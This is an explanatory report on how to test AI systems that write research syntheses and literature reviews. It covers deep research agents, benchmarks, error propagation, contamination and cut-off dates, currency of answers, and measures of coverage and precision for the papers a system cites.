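# Testing Whether AI Systems Can Usefully Summarise the State of AI Research

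## What a research synthesis is and how AI systems write one

A research synthesis is an organised account of what a body of research shows, where its findings conflict and what nobody yet knows. Researchers write syntheses before starting a project, and governments and funders commission them before making a decision. AI systems can now write a long synthesis with citations in minutes. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text to produce new text. The quality of a synthesis written this way depends a lot on what kind the reader wanted and what process the system followed.

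"Research synthesis" is a loose term. Schick-Makaroff, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *What Synthesis Methodology Should I Use?*, use it for any approach to combining and integrating research findings. Cooper and Hedges, in *Research Synthesis as a Scientific Process*, divide the work into six stages: formulating the problem, searching the literature, evaluating the data, analysing them, interpreting the results and presenting them to the public.

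Searching is only one of those stages. A search engine that returns the fifty most relevant papers on a topic doesn't combine their findings, and neither does a set of one-paper summaries. *Taking knowledge users’ knowledge needs into account in health*, a framework for choosing between kinds of review, lists the annotated bibliography among its products and notes that this format does not analyse findings across sources. If two papers disagree, the reason usually isn't in either summary.

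Proposing new research is a separate task from synthesising existing work. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, distinguish the two because a new idea raises questions of novelty and feasibility that an account of existing work does not. But reading the literature can itself produce a new hypothesis. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, recalls that in 1986 Don Swanson linked research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, when no publication connected the two directly. King calls a system that searches the literature under close human direction a scientific assistant, and reserves the name "AI Scientist" for systems that also form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their theories.

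### What a researcher may be asking for

Someone who asks for "a summary of the field" could want several different things. A field overview, or survey, maps a whole area, so it needs wide coverage and a sensible structure. A cited answer addresses one question as far as the evidence allows, with a source for each claim. OpenScholar, a system that searches open-access papers, writes these. A related-work section describes earlier research in relation to the new paper it appears in, so the writer has to decide what to stress and where the new work fits in. To make a comparison table, the writer must first decide which properties to compare.

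A survey written by an AI system can be rated highly for content and still be a poor source of answers to specific questions. Zhang and colleagues describe a test called SurveyBench, in which a language model answered quiz questions using only passages from AI-written surveys on 20 topics. Surveys from a system listed as DeepResearch scored 4.42 out of 5 for content but only 1.97 out of 10 on topic-specific questions. Those from another system, LLM×MapReduce-V2, scored slightly lower for content (4.20) but higher on the questions (3.19), so a reader choosing between the two by content ratings would have picked the surveys that did worse on the questions.

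### Memory, retrieval and deep research

The crudest method is to ask a language model to write a synthesis using only what it learned in training. The model can't cover studies published after its training data ends, and it can cite papers that don't exist.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system also searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model before it writes. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of retrieval in *AutoSurvey*, an early system for writing whole academic surveys. Each survey cost about $1.20 and took about three minutes. Without retrieval, the system's citation recall, the share of claims that the cited sources fully support, fell from about 82% to 60%. Its citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to, fell from 77% to 52%.

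Retrieving sources does not ensure that they are correct, that they are the right version, or that the text represents them faithfully, as Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Auto-Research*, a review of AI tools for every stage of research. Models can also disregard the evidence they retrieve. *Mr.LHDR* (2026) tested 25 systems on long research tasks that mix text and images, and found that "knowledge override" was the most common type of failure among deep research systems. The label suggests that these systems relied on the model's stored knowledge over the material they had retrieved.

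A deep research agent plans, searches, reads and writes over many steps to produce a cited report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, or stop. The agent chooses each action based on everything it has read so far. This is the main difference from plain retrieval, where searching ends before reading starts. It lets the agent follow up unexpected findings, though the agent may spend many steps on one and learn nothing useful.

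### How a system writes one, step by step

Most of these systems follow similar steps, which *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes as planning, execution, synthesis and review. AutoSurvey is a useful example because its developers published the settings for each step, though its models and scores are now out of date.

The first step is to split the question into smaller ones. If a system treats "do AI coding tools speed up experienced programmers?" as a question about programmers in general, it will return a well-cited answer to the wrong question, and careful work later won't fix that. *From Fluent to Verifiable* cites an earlier analysis of systems with several cooperating agents, in which 44.2% of failures came from poor specifications, misread tasks and bad splits. A plan can also seem reasonable at first and prove wrong later. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research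 Agents?* (2025) lists "rigid planning" as a separate failure type, in which the agent works through its list in order even when the early results show that the list was wrong.

The system then searches for sources. Yu and colleagues sorted the mistakes they found in logs of agent runs. Some are mundane, such as dead links, pages that block automated visitors, or a web address typed into a text search. Others are strategic, such as relying on the two-line snippets in search results without opening the page, repeating nearly the same query after it has failed, or stopping before there is enough evidence. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) examines agents that settle on one line of search too early. The share of failures caused by bad exploration varies greatly by task. It was only about 6% on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, where more failures came from the final writing-up, but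 exploration failures dominated on another question set. Figures from one benchmark may not apply to literature reviews at all.

A search returns far more papers than a model can use, so the system ranks them and keeps the top of the list. AutoSurvey converted each paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects, and selected the 1,200 papers closest to the topic out of 530,000. It used those papers only to write the outline, then searched the database again for each section. A paper that falls below the cut-off both times has no effect on the survey. This ranking ignores quality, so a careless paper squarely on the topic outranks a careful one slightly outside it. Cooper and Hedges make the evaluation of data a separate stage of a synthesis, but AutoSurvey has no such stage.

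The next step is to write an outline. Wang and colleagues had the model draft outlines from abstracts alone, in random batches small enough for it to read, and then merge them into one outline with eight sections. If two papers that contradict each other fall in different batches, no draft outline is based on both. An outline may also include a heading that the sources don't cover, such as "real-world deployment", and the model still has to fill that section. Yu and colleagues find that invented content commonly appears when a report's structure requires information that the agent never found.

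For drafting, AutoSurvey wrote its sections in parallel. Each section had 60 papers to draw on, but the model saw only up to the first 1,500 tokens of each paper's main text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Wang and colleagues then examined 100 claims that their cited sources did not support:

- In 51 the claim stretched the source's conclusion to a broader setting.
- In 39 the citation didn't belong with the claim. One cited a paper for the European data protection law when that paper merely mentioned the law.
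- In 10 the text misstated what the source said.

They blame the overgeneralising on the model's reliance on memory. The short reading window may also contribute, since authors tend to state their claims broadly at the start of a paper and put the limits near the end.

The last step, checking and revising, seems to be the weakest. AutoSurvey had a polishing round meant to correct wrong citations, but removing it only lowered citation precision from 77.2% to 76.4% and the average content score from 4.57 to 4.56 out of 5. Newer systems have the same weakness. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) ran eight combinations of model and surrounding software on 100 research tasks, catalogued 45 patterns of failure, and traced them to one shortcoming: agents don't check what they wrote against what they found, or revise it when the findings don't support it.

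### How an early mistake travels

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 agent runs and had experts mark harmful stretches, where the agent committed to a claim without support or a later step treated such a claim as established. Failed searches and abandoned guesses didn't count. At least one harmful stretch appeared in 67.7% of all runs and in 36.9% of the runs that reached the right answer. Grading only the final answer would miss the errors in that second group. Searching was frequent and had a fairly low error rate, while making decisions and writing the final answer had much higher ones. Most tasks had short, checkable answers, so this is indirect evidence about long reports.

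In *Mr.LHDR*, where later steps depend on earlier ones, the failure rate rises from 48.8% in the first third of the steps to 55.3% in the middle third and 69.3% in the last. Mistakes carried over from earlier steps would produce this pattern, but so would harder final steps, and the totals don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, come closer to separating them. They studied the components of three open-source deep research systems that topped a public leaderboard in May 2026. In each system, one component condenses web pages, another turns the results into research notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compared sampled sentences from each component with the material that component had received, so that errors inherited from an earlier component did not count against a later one.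 They counted unsupported statements and faulty or missing citations as errors. A language model made the comparisons, and it agreed with human annotators 76% of the time on 50 test sentences.

| System | Mistakes when handling one page | Mistakes in research notes | Mistakes when assembling the report | Citation recall of the finished report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 3.8% | 70.8% | 30.9% | 58.7% |
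| MS-Agent | 0.9% | 46.6% | 16.8% | 28.5% |
| TrajectoryKit | 14.9% | 50.0% | 92.5% | 7.1% |

TrajectoryKit is the most interesting row because the same small model did every job. That model summarised single pages tolerably well but did badly when it had to combine them. (AI-Q's 3.8% is for extracts copied word for word, which is easier than summarising.) This is the best evidence in the study that summarising a paper and synthesising a literature are different skills, and that a good score for summaries is a poor guide to the quality of syntheses.

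The study also traced errors in the finished reports back to their origin. Some began when the searching component made up a claim, which the notes and then the report repeated. But in AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors traced to the orchestrator, the last stage. This probably undercounts inherited errors, because the tracing works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first fault it finds, so it misses any earlier error beneath a newer one.

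One attempted repair gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the pages instead of notes. Over 50 questions, citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors on recall are about four points, so the true gain in recall could easily be smaller or larger.

### What makes AI research a hard subject

AI research makes every one of these steps harder, partly because there is so much of it. *AutoSurvey* counted over 4,000 new preprints with "Large Language Model" in the title or abstract in the first four months of 2024. A preprint is a paper that its authors post before peer review and often revise later, so a system may cite a number that the current version no longer contains.

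Much of the news about AI research is never published as a paper. AI companies also announce results in blog posts and in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. AutoSurvey searched only papers from the preprint server arXiv, so it could not find results that appeared only on a company's website. Human reviewers have had to adapt to this. Kong and colleagues monitored software repositories and leaderboards for tools that no formal publication had covered, and they left out closed systems whose makers had released too little information to assess.

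Results also go out of date quickly, as new papers appear and newer models are released. Zhang and colleagues closed their literature search on 10 May 2026. By the end of September, Hirsch and colleagues' tracing study, *Mr.LHDR* and *Explore Before Committing* had appeared. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* appeared in June 2026 but tested models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A synthesis that repeats its 67.7% figure without the models' names and dates is accurate but misleading.

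Some knowledge stays inside companies altogether. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and report that 17 of them expected companies to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. (Their chart shows a smaller share. Of the 20 with a clear view on models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release.) The question was about models, not findings, but the reason mentioned most often, keeping an advantage over competitors, applies equally to findings. Searching public sources cannot recover this knowledge, so a synthesis can at most indicate where the public record stops.

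### Why forecasters care

Forecasters of AI progress want to know whether AI can speed up AI research, because faster research would produce better AI, which could speed up research again. Field and colleagues found that 20 of their 25 interviewees counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Automating it is also a stated aim of the industry. For example, OpenAI plans to build automated researchers.

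Part of such a system's job would be to read the literature. For *Automation of AI R&D*, a report for the forecasting institute Epoch AI, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers about their working days. Seven brought up studying other people's work, although it wasn't on the list of tasks under discussion. They typically meant a literature review early in a project. One would "start with a short literature review" to make sure the idea was new. A researcher who misses an earlier paper can spend months repeating its work, and interviewees stressed how much the first decisions in a project matter.

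All eight of Owen's interviewees expected automation over the next five years to centre on implementation work such as programming and debugging. The two most optimistic thought that by 2029 agents would carry out experiments from a plain-language description. This happened sooner than they expected. Kong and colleagues, covering developments up to June 2026, describe one system that ran more than 20 experiments overnight and cut unsupported claims from its own draft, and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

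Synthesis can only speed up the part of AI research that somebody has written down, and better search won't change that. One interview participant spent much of the working day on faults in large computing clusters, and said that most of this would never appear in a typical research paper.

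## Choosing the questions and the conditions of the test

A test of AI-written syntheses should start from how the synthesis will be used. A researcher checking whether anyone has already tried their idea for a training method needs a cited answer, and a single missed paper can make it worthless. A funder choosing between research areas needs a field overview, in which one missed paper hardly matters but a missing subfield does. A team picking benchmarks for its next model needs a comparison table with this month's numbers. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of evaluation methods, similarly recommend matching the measure to the use, with overviews judged on coverage and organisation, and answers to questions on how well they are supported. The use also determines what the system should receive at the start and which mistakes should be penalised most.

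### Where the questions come from

The obvious source of test questions is what people already type into deep research systems, because those queries have a realistic mix and are realistically vague. But the companies that run the systems hold the logs, so few outsiders can use them. *DRACO* (2026) reports that none of the other deep research benchmarks it compares itself with draws directly on a widely available commercial system. Many use human-written tasks inspired by real use, and others generate their tasks automatically. Real queries also don't come with right answers, and people probably don't ask questions they expect the system to get wrong.

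Working researchers are a better source of questions if the aim is to help them. *ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gathered several hundred questions from laboratory discussions, interviews with leading AI researchers and scientific forums, then kept 65, on 35 AI subjects. It sorted these into technical details, literature review and "open consulting", which covers emerging trends and strategic advice. For each question, one AI researcher drafted a rubric, a weighted list of points that a good answer should include, and another reviewed it. Both worked from material that a language model had extracted from sources such as the original discussion and relevant papers.

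In March and April 2025, OpenAI Deep Research met 70% of the weighted rubric points and Gemini Deep Research met 69%. The other deep research systems met 44% to 48%, and GPT-4o with ordinary web search met 36%. OpenAI's system gave citations for only 34% of its claims, and the sources supported 84% of those cited claims, which suggests that fewer than a third of all its claims had a supporting source. For Gemini, the figure is about half.

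All the systems did best on open consulting, where the top ones scored above 76%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the systems work well as partners for generating research ideas. But a rubric for an open-ended question may be easier to satisfy than one for a technical question, which has fewer right answers. Scoring human experts' answers on the same rubrics would help decide between these explanations.

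Published surveys are the most convenient source of test questions, because each provides an expert's choice of papers and structure to compare against. *SurveyGen* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 4,200 of them. The collection stops at December 2024, and a topic usually gets a survey only after many people have worked on it, so a test built this way leaves out the newest areas. The system can also find the published survey online.

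*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) builds its questions from newly posted papers. The system receives a paper's abstract and has to write the related-work section, which an evaluation program compares with the original. The main test set has 63 computer science papers posted between April and June 2025, all accepted at conferences. Because a program collects the papers, the set is easy to renew. Systems could search only arXiv, and a filter removed anything published after the given paper.

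OpenAI's Deep Research had the highest average score, 0.31 out of 1. An AI judge (a language model used for marking) rated its sections at least as well organised as the human ones in 86% of comparisons. But its sections contained only 39% of the key facts in the human versions and cited 19% of the important references. The results were similar for a second set of 200 papers from November 2025, which also covers physics, biology and economics.

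However, that 0.31 is a geometric mean of seven measures, so one very low score drags the whole average down. One of the seven compares the citation counts of the sources the system chose with those of the sources the human authors chose. Every system except OpenAI's scored below 0.03 on it. Without this measure, OpenAI's average rises from 0.31 to 0.36, but the average for Patel and colleagues' own pipeline, running GPT-4.1 and o3, rises from 0.29 to 0.53, putting it ahead. Citation counts are also a bad measure for anyone who cares about current research, since a paper posted last month has had no time to collect citations.

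A sensible test for AI research would take its main questions from working researchers and add a larger, cheaper set from new papers. Surveys are still useful for finding where a system goes wrong.

### What the system receives

Evaluators can't tell from a low score on a whole synthesis whether the system failed to find the papers or failed to use them. They can separate the two by changing what they give the system. Bao and colleagues used three conditions: the topic alone with no search, the topic plus automatic retrieval, and a human author's own papers and outline. They tried two kinds of retrieval, one that ranked papers only by similarity to the topic and one that also weighed their impact and variety. The results below are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 120 highly cited surveys in four fields. Reference overlap is a combined score for how many of the chosen papers were right and how many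 of the right papers were chosen.

| What the system had | Overlap with the human references | Key points recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 7.8% | 46.6% |
| Topic and similarity search | 5.9% | 42.2% |
| Topic and quality-aware search | 16.7% | 50.3% |
| Human-chosen papers and outline | not scored | 54.7% |

Similarity search did worse than no search, even though only 36% of the references the model produced from memory were real papers. Irrelevant papers may have displaced useful information the model had learned in training, or its training data may have included these well-known surveys. The second possibility would bias this comparison, because a model writing from memory gains the most from having memorised the answer. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that possibility and argue that it should hardly affect comparisons, because every method ran on the same mainstream models, but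 using the same models doesn't remove that advantage.

Supplying the papers' abstracts and the outline added only about four points to the best retrieval result. Abstracts leave out most of what a survey author would have read. *DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead supplies the full text of every paper in a survey's bibliography, often more than a million words. It has 96 tasks, each with about 200 checklist items. A correct item earns a point, a missing item earns nothing and a wrong item loses a point. Getting most of a group right, say eight methods out of ten, can be enough for full marks. Some items concern structure, such as the columns of a table, and the instructions specify that structure so that a system doesn't lose marks for choosing a different but sensible one.

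The original surveys scored 96%. GPT-5.2 scored 28% when it wrote from summaries of the papers in a single pass, and 33% when it first planned, then read selected papers in full, then wrote section by section. Qwen3-235B scored 25% and 36% with the same two methods. Most of what these models wrote on the checklist items was correct (95% for GPT-5.2 with planning), so omissions lowered their scores far more than errors did. In the final polishing step, GPT-5.2 often referred back to its earlier draft instead of printing the full text. It scored 37% on the 59 tasks where it printed the full text.

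Patel and colleagues ran a similar check, simulating perfect search by giving their pipeline the important references directly. The share of key facts it included rose from 31% to 53%, which recovered about a third of the missing facts. Some of the facts still missing may come from references that their method classed as unimportant, but much of the loss seems to happen in the writing. These figures are good evidence that searching and writing fail separately, but because all the models tested are from 2025, they are weak evidence of how often current models fail at either.

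Evaluators who have the resources should run both versions, as *TaxoBench* (2026) does for sorting papers into a hierarchy. It tests seven deep research products from start to finish, and separately tests models on papers an expert has already chosen.

The wording of the request seems to matter less. When Patel and colleagues replaced each abstract with a single research question, the systems ranked in nearly the same order on most measures. This is reassuring because someone starting a project has a question but no abstract. However, a model wrote those questions from the finished abstracts, so they were probably clearer than a real researcher's would be.

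### Access, budget and attempts

One system may have the full text of a paper while another has only the abstract because the publisher charges for the rest. Paywalls matter less in AI than in medicine, but they still matter, since only about 63% of the references in Patel and colleagues' sample were on arXiv. Evaluators should give every system the same access as the intended reader, so that the results don't partly reflect differences in library subscriptions.

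Budgets are harder to equalise. Kong and colleagues point out that published evaluations differ in their base models, prompts, tools, computing budgets and amount of human help. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on the same 24 cases with different surrounding software. The model scored 45% inside the benchmark's own research software and 57% inside LangChain's open-source Open Deep Research. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 52%, so the choice of software determined whether DeepSeek's model ranked above or below it. Because a score reflects the whole configuration, a report should give the model, software, search tool, time and cost.

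The number of attempts can change a result as much as the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues describe MLE-bench, a test on machine-learning competitions, in which o1-preview reached medal standard in 16.9% of single attempts. With eight attempts per competition, it reached that standard at least once in 34.1% of competitions. They also note that a 32-hour human result in another test, RE-Bench, was the best of four separate eight-hour attempts.

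The fair score for a system is its average over single attempts, reported with how much they vary, unless the system itself chooses among its drafts. In a competition, an automatic grader can pick out the best of eight attempts. No such grader exists for a research synthesis, so a researcher would have to read all eight reports to find the good one, and would lose the time the system was supposed to save.

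### What a result permits one to conclude

Zhang and colleagues distinguish five levels of claim, according to the evidence behind them. The right-hand column applies each level to a synthesis.

| Level | What the evidence concerns | A claim it would permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface plausibility | Style and appearance | "It reads like a survey." |
| 2. Task correctness | Success on defined inputs under defined checks | "Given these papers, it covered 35% of this checklist." |
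| 3. Process-grounded competence | How the system carried out the work or made its decisions, checked against criteria | "It compared the conflicting studies before it chose between them." |
| 4. Human- or utility-calibrated performance | The judgments or outcomes of a defined group of people | "These 20 researchers preferred it", or "they finished sooner with it." |
| 5. Scientific contribution | Novelty, methods, results, interpretation and validation, by the standards of the field | "It advanced the field." |

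A claim about process requires someone to check the stored logs against a standard. Level 4 covers several different claims, because researchers can prefer a text that is less accurate or saves them no time. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the evaluations they classified reach only task correctness. They treat scientific contribution as a direction for future tests and describe the levels as an aid to interpretation, not a validated scale.

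The levels are most useful for catching conclusions that go beyond their evidence. ResearcherBench measures whether answers contain the points on a rubric, which is evidence of task correctness. Xu and colleagues conclude that their findings validate the potential of these systems as "innovative research partners". Supporting that conclusion would take evidence of what happens when researchers work with the systems, and no one in the study worked with them. Researchers did rate ten responses, but the purpose was to check the AI judge.

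### Contamination and cut-off dates

Contamination means a system has had access to the test's answers, so its score overstates its ability. The best-known source is training data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites a careful re-creation of a well-known mathematics test on which accuracy fell by up to 8%. According to the survey, contamination will probably affect tests of reproduction and discovery most, because their answers come from published papers that models have very likely seen. Tests built from published surveys have the same weakness.

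Systems that search the web can also find the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this on six sets of mostly medical questions. They distinguished three kinds of leak, in which a search returns pages about the benchmark, the text of a question, or a question together with its answer. In one older set, the agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. In another set, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions.

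Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. The estimate is shaky because it compares questions with and without leaks and assumes that the two groups were equally hard. On one set, the agent did worse on questions where benchmark pages turned up (88% against 93% on the rest), perhaps because it searches more when a question is hard. A leak could do much more damage in a survey-based test, where the agent could find the entire reference survey. DeepSynth-Eval therefore gave the commercial systems it tested a list of permitted sources and told them to ignore anything published after the survey.

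Telling a system to ignore later material may not be enough, and a search engine's date filter doesn't reliably exclude that material either. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to search for pages from before the opening dates of 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cut-off, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI judge did the scoring, and it matched human labels exactly on 76% of a sample.

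The leaks occurred because site owners update old pages, sidebars show new headlines next to old articles, and some pages carry the wrong date. A page can also leak information through what it omits. If a timeline runs to 2025 without mentioning a war, a reader can infer that there was none. Many AI research pages have similar problems. A leaderboard that went online in 2024 shows today's scores, and authors revise their preprints, which is why Patel and colleagues use only the first version of each test paper.

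El Lahib and colleagues recommend stored, time-stamped copies of the web. Epoch AI describes one such system, RetroSearch, which shows agents pages from an earlier snapshot so that every model faces the same conditions. But El Lahib and colleagues also mention a system that orders its stored pages by live Google rankings, which may reflect what later turned out to be important.

The alternative is to keep replacing the questions. LiveBench, a general test of language models, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record-breaking performance. But Kong and colleagues warn that newer questions differ in topic, difficulty and community standards, so a higher score in June than in January may only mean that June's questions were easier. Running an older model on the new questions gives a fixed point for comparison. *TaxoBench* includes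 the previous generation of models for a similar reason.

### Currency as a test of its own

Using a frozen snapshot of sources makes a test fair, but it can't show whether a system can report what happened last week, which readers of AI research summaries often need to know. Checking citations doesn't solve this, because an outdated claim can have a good source. The test needs separate questions to check whether summaries are up to date, and the best ones are those whose right answer has recently changed.

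Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, shows how quickly published results can go out of date. Phan and colleagues reported in the benchmark's paper of January 2025 that the best model scored 8% on the full set. Wang and colleagues quote 38.6% for xAI's Grok 4 with web access and 44.4% for the larger Grok 4 Heavy. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. An AI system that relied on papers from early 2025 could cite Phan and colleagues correctly when it wrote that the best models fail more than nine in ten of these questions, but the claim would be badly out of date.

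SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, went out of date in a different way. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI reported that September. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. So a synthesis could quote the latest score and still mislead anyone choosing a benchmark. The correct answer is now a warning about the test, which a system that only looks for the newest score will miss.

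DeepSynth-Eval's marking scheme suits these questions well, since it treats a wrong statement as worse than a gap. Suppose that evaluators ask three questions on 30 November 2026, and the system answers from papers written in early 2025:

| Question | Answer from older papers | Correct answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the best score on Humanity's Last Exam when its paper came out? | 8% | 8% | +1 |
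| What is the best score now? | 8% | 74.2%, with tools | −1 |
| Is SWE-bench Verified still a good way to compare leading models? | Yes | OpenAI says not, because of leaked problems and faulty tests | −1 |

The total is −1 out of a possible 3, even if every answer has a source that appears to support it. A synthesis with "8% in January 2025" and no claim about the present would get 0 on the second question, because it omits the current figure but contains nothing false. One with Grok 4 Heavy's 44.4% as the current record would still get −1, though it is less out of date. Evaluators can record that difference by also noting how many months old each answer is.

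An answer should get full marks only if it gives both the score and the conditions under which the model was tested. Grok 4 scored 25.4% without web access and 38.6% with it, so tools alone can add 13 points. If a synthesis compares a score of 74.2% with tools to an earlier score without them, attributing the whole difference to better models is a mistake that more recent sources won't fix.

When a system fails one of these questions, evaluators can give it the up-to-date page and ask again. If it now answers correctly, the problem was its search. If it repeats the old figure, it is relying on its memory instead of the page, the "knowledge override" that *Mr.LHDR* found very common.

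The answer key also goes out of date. One of ResearcherBench's literature-review questions is about the strengths and limits of AI agents, based on research "since June 2024". That period covered less than a year when Xu and colleagues ran their test, and it now covers almost two and a half years. A system that answered well today could lose marks for leaving out points that mattered in early 2025. Each line of a key therefore needs a date, and somebody has to check it again on the day of the test.

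A test of whether a system is up to date also needs some questions whose answers haven't changed, and some where a recent claim turned out to be wrong. Without them, a system could do well just by preferring whatever was published last.

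## Checking the papers found and the claims made

Evaluators can count how many relevant papers a system found and how many claims in its synthesis those papers support. The counting is easy, but someone must first decide which papers are relevant and what counts as support, and those decisions can change a score by tens of points.

### Coverage and precision

Suppose experts list 100 papers that belong in a synthesis. A system returns 60 papers, and 42 of them are on the experts' list. Coverage, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of the experts' list that the system found, here 42%. Precision is the share of the papers it returned that are on the list, here 70%.

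- Coverage = papers on both lists ÷ papers on the experts' list = 42 ÷ 100 = 42%
- Precision = papers on both lists ÷ papers the system returned = 42 ÷ 60 = 70%

Now the experts read the other 18 papers and accept 9 of them. Precision rises to 51 ÷ 60, or 85%. If the 9 papers join the list, coverage rises only slightly, to 51 ÷ 109, or 47%. The system's output hasn't changed, and precision went up by 15 points because the experts recognised papers they had left out. Nobody has counted the relevant papers that both the experts and the system missed, so the true coverage could be lower than either coverage figure.

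Evaluators also have to decide when two entries are the same paper, because a preprint and its published version can have different dates and even titles. In *DeepSurvey-Bench*, a test of AI-written surveys, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) found 242 duplicates among their initial 1,367 records of human surveys. Unless evaluators first merge the versions of each paper, a system can lose points for citing the preprint of a paper on the list.

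### Human reference lists as a standard

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the same arithmetic. For each of eight research projects, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic chose up to 50 important papers. Other students, new to the projects, gave three AI systems from mid-2025 a short description of each project and asked for up to 50 papers. For every system, less than 6% of the combined human and AI papers appeared on both lists.

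The experts then checked the papers the AI systems had found and marked the irrelevant ones. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts, with coverage measured against the experts' 194 papers.

| System | Papers returned | Also on the experts' lists | Coverage | Precision against the lists | Precision after the experts judged the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 157 | 18 | 9% | 11% | 87% |
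| ChatGPT-4o | 219 | 17 | 9% | 8% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 325 | 11 | 6% | 3% | 52% |

The experts thought that most of ChatGPT Deep Research's list was relevant, although a reader who saw only the fifth column would dismiss it. The last column probably overstates relevance a little, because it counts every paper that an expert didn't mark as irrelevant. The overlap is lower than it needed to be, because a paper counted as shared only if the expert and the system had put it in the same category, such as "recent" or "highly cited". The experts also listed only the papers they thought most important, so they may have known about some of the papers they "missed" and left them out.

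In July 2026 Hell and colleagues repeated one project, on a theory of the early universe, with ChatGPT Pro 5.5. It returned 44 papers with correct bibliographic details, whereas about 3% of the older systems' references were invented and 64% had at least one wrong detail. But only 4 of its papers were among the expert's 14, the same number as for ChatGPT-4o. The expert had included basic papers on field theory, while both versions of ChatGPT chose papers that closely matched the keywords in the project description. One project is weak evidence, but it suggests that a newer model can cite papers more accurately without its selection matching the expert's any better.

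The expert's list may be the wrong standard. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, using 250 computer science papers from June 2025. They had an AI judge rate each reference from 0 to 5 for its relevance to the paper citing it. Only 51% of the human authors' references scored 3 (moderately relevant) or higher, compared with 86% to 88% of the papers in lists of the same length from the two best AI ranking methods.

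That comparison favours the AI methods, because they look for papers whose titles and abstracts suit the citing paper, and the judge rated relevance from the same information. Some of the human references with very low scores were PyTorch (a software library), Adam (a standard method for training neural networks) and ResNet (a well-known image model). Authors cite these because they used or built on them, and an abstract can't show that. Sahu and colleagues accept that such citations are defensible, but object that they make up nearly half of the human lists. Their own scores suggest a smaller share. About 38% of human references scored exactly 2, which the judge's instructions define as a peripheral treatment of the subject, and only about 10% scored lower. So most of the "irrelevant" half may have some bearing on the topic. No human checked the judge's ratings.

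Favouritism doesn't explain the low scores either. Human authors cited work by their direct collaborators 2.5 times as often as the best ranking methods did (5.1% of references against about 2%). By the study's formal definition, these papers share an author with the citing paper, so the figure seems to reflect mostly self-citation. The judge rated these papers slightly above the other human references (56 out of 100 against about 51), so dropping them would lower the human lists' average score.

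A human list is therefore a reasonable standard for which papers a synthesis must include, but a poor basis for counting an unlisted paper as a mistake. The list is more useful if the experts also mark each paper as essential, useful or background, and judge the unlisted papers the system found before evaluators calculate precision. Judging those papers takes expert time, but the physics study suggests that skipping this step can make a system's good list look useless.

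### How many papers the system may return

Sahu and colleagues built a search system that drafts keyword queries from a paper's full text, then follows the reference lists of the papers it finds, up to three steps out. Its recall was above 80%, compared with below 20% for a plain keyword search.

The system needed about 10,000 papers to reach 80% recall. Each test paper had about 37 references on average, so the reader would have roughly 30 of them among the 10,000. In the first 100 papers, the best version had a recall of 22% and a precision of 8%. The 80% figure is useful to someone building the next stage of a system, because a ranking method can't recover a paper that the search never collected. For a researcher with limited time, the figures at 20 or 100 papers matter more. The system also worked from the finished paper (without its citations), and somebody starting a project has nothing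 like that.

Deep research agents have the opposite problem, because they cite very few papers. *Lacuna* (Weiss, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a linked map of more than 730,000 machine-learning papers and an agent that writes reports from it. Weiss, Li and colleagues asked four agents for reports on the subjects of 25 published surveys. The surveys cited about 140 papers each, while the agents' reports cited about 6 to 16. An agent that cites 16 papers can cover at most about 11% of such a survey's citations, even if the survey cites every one of them.

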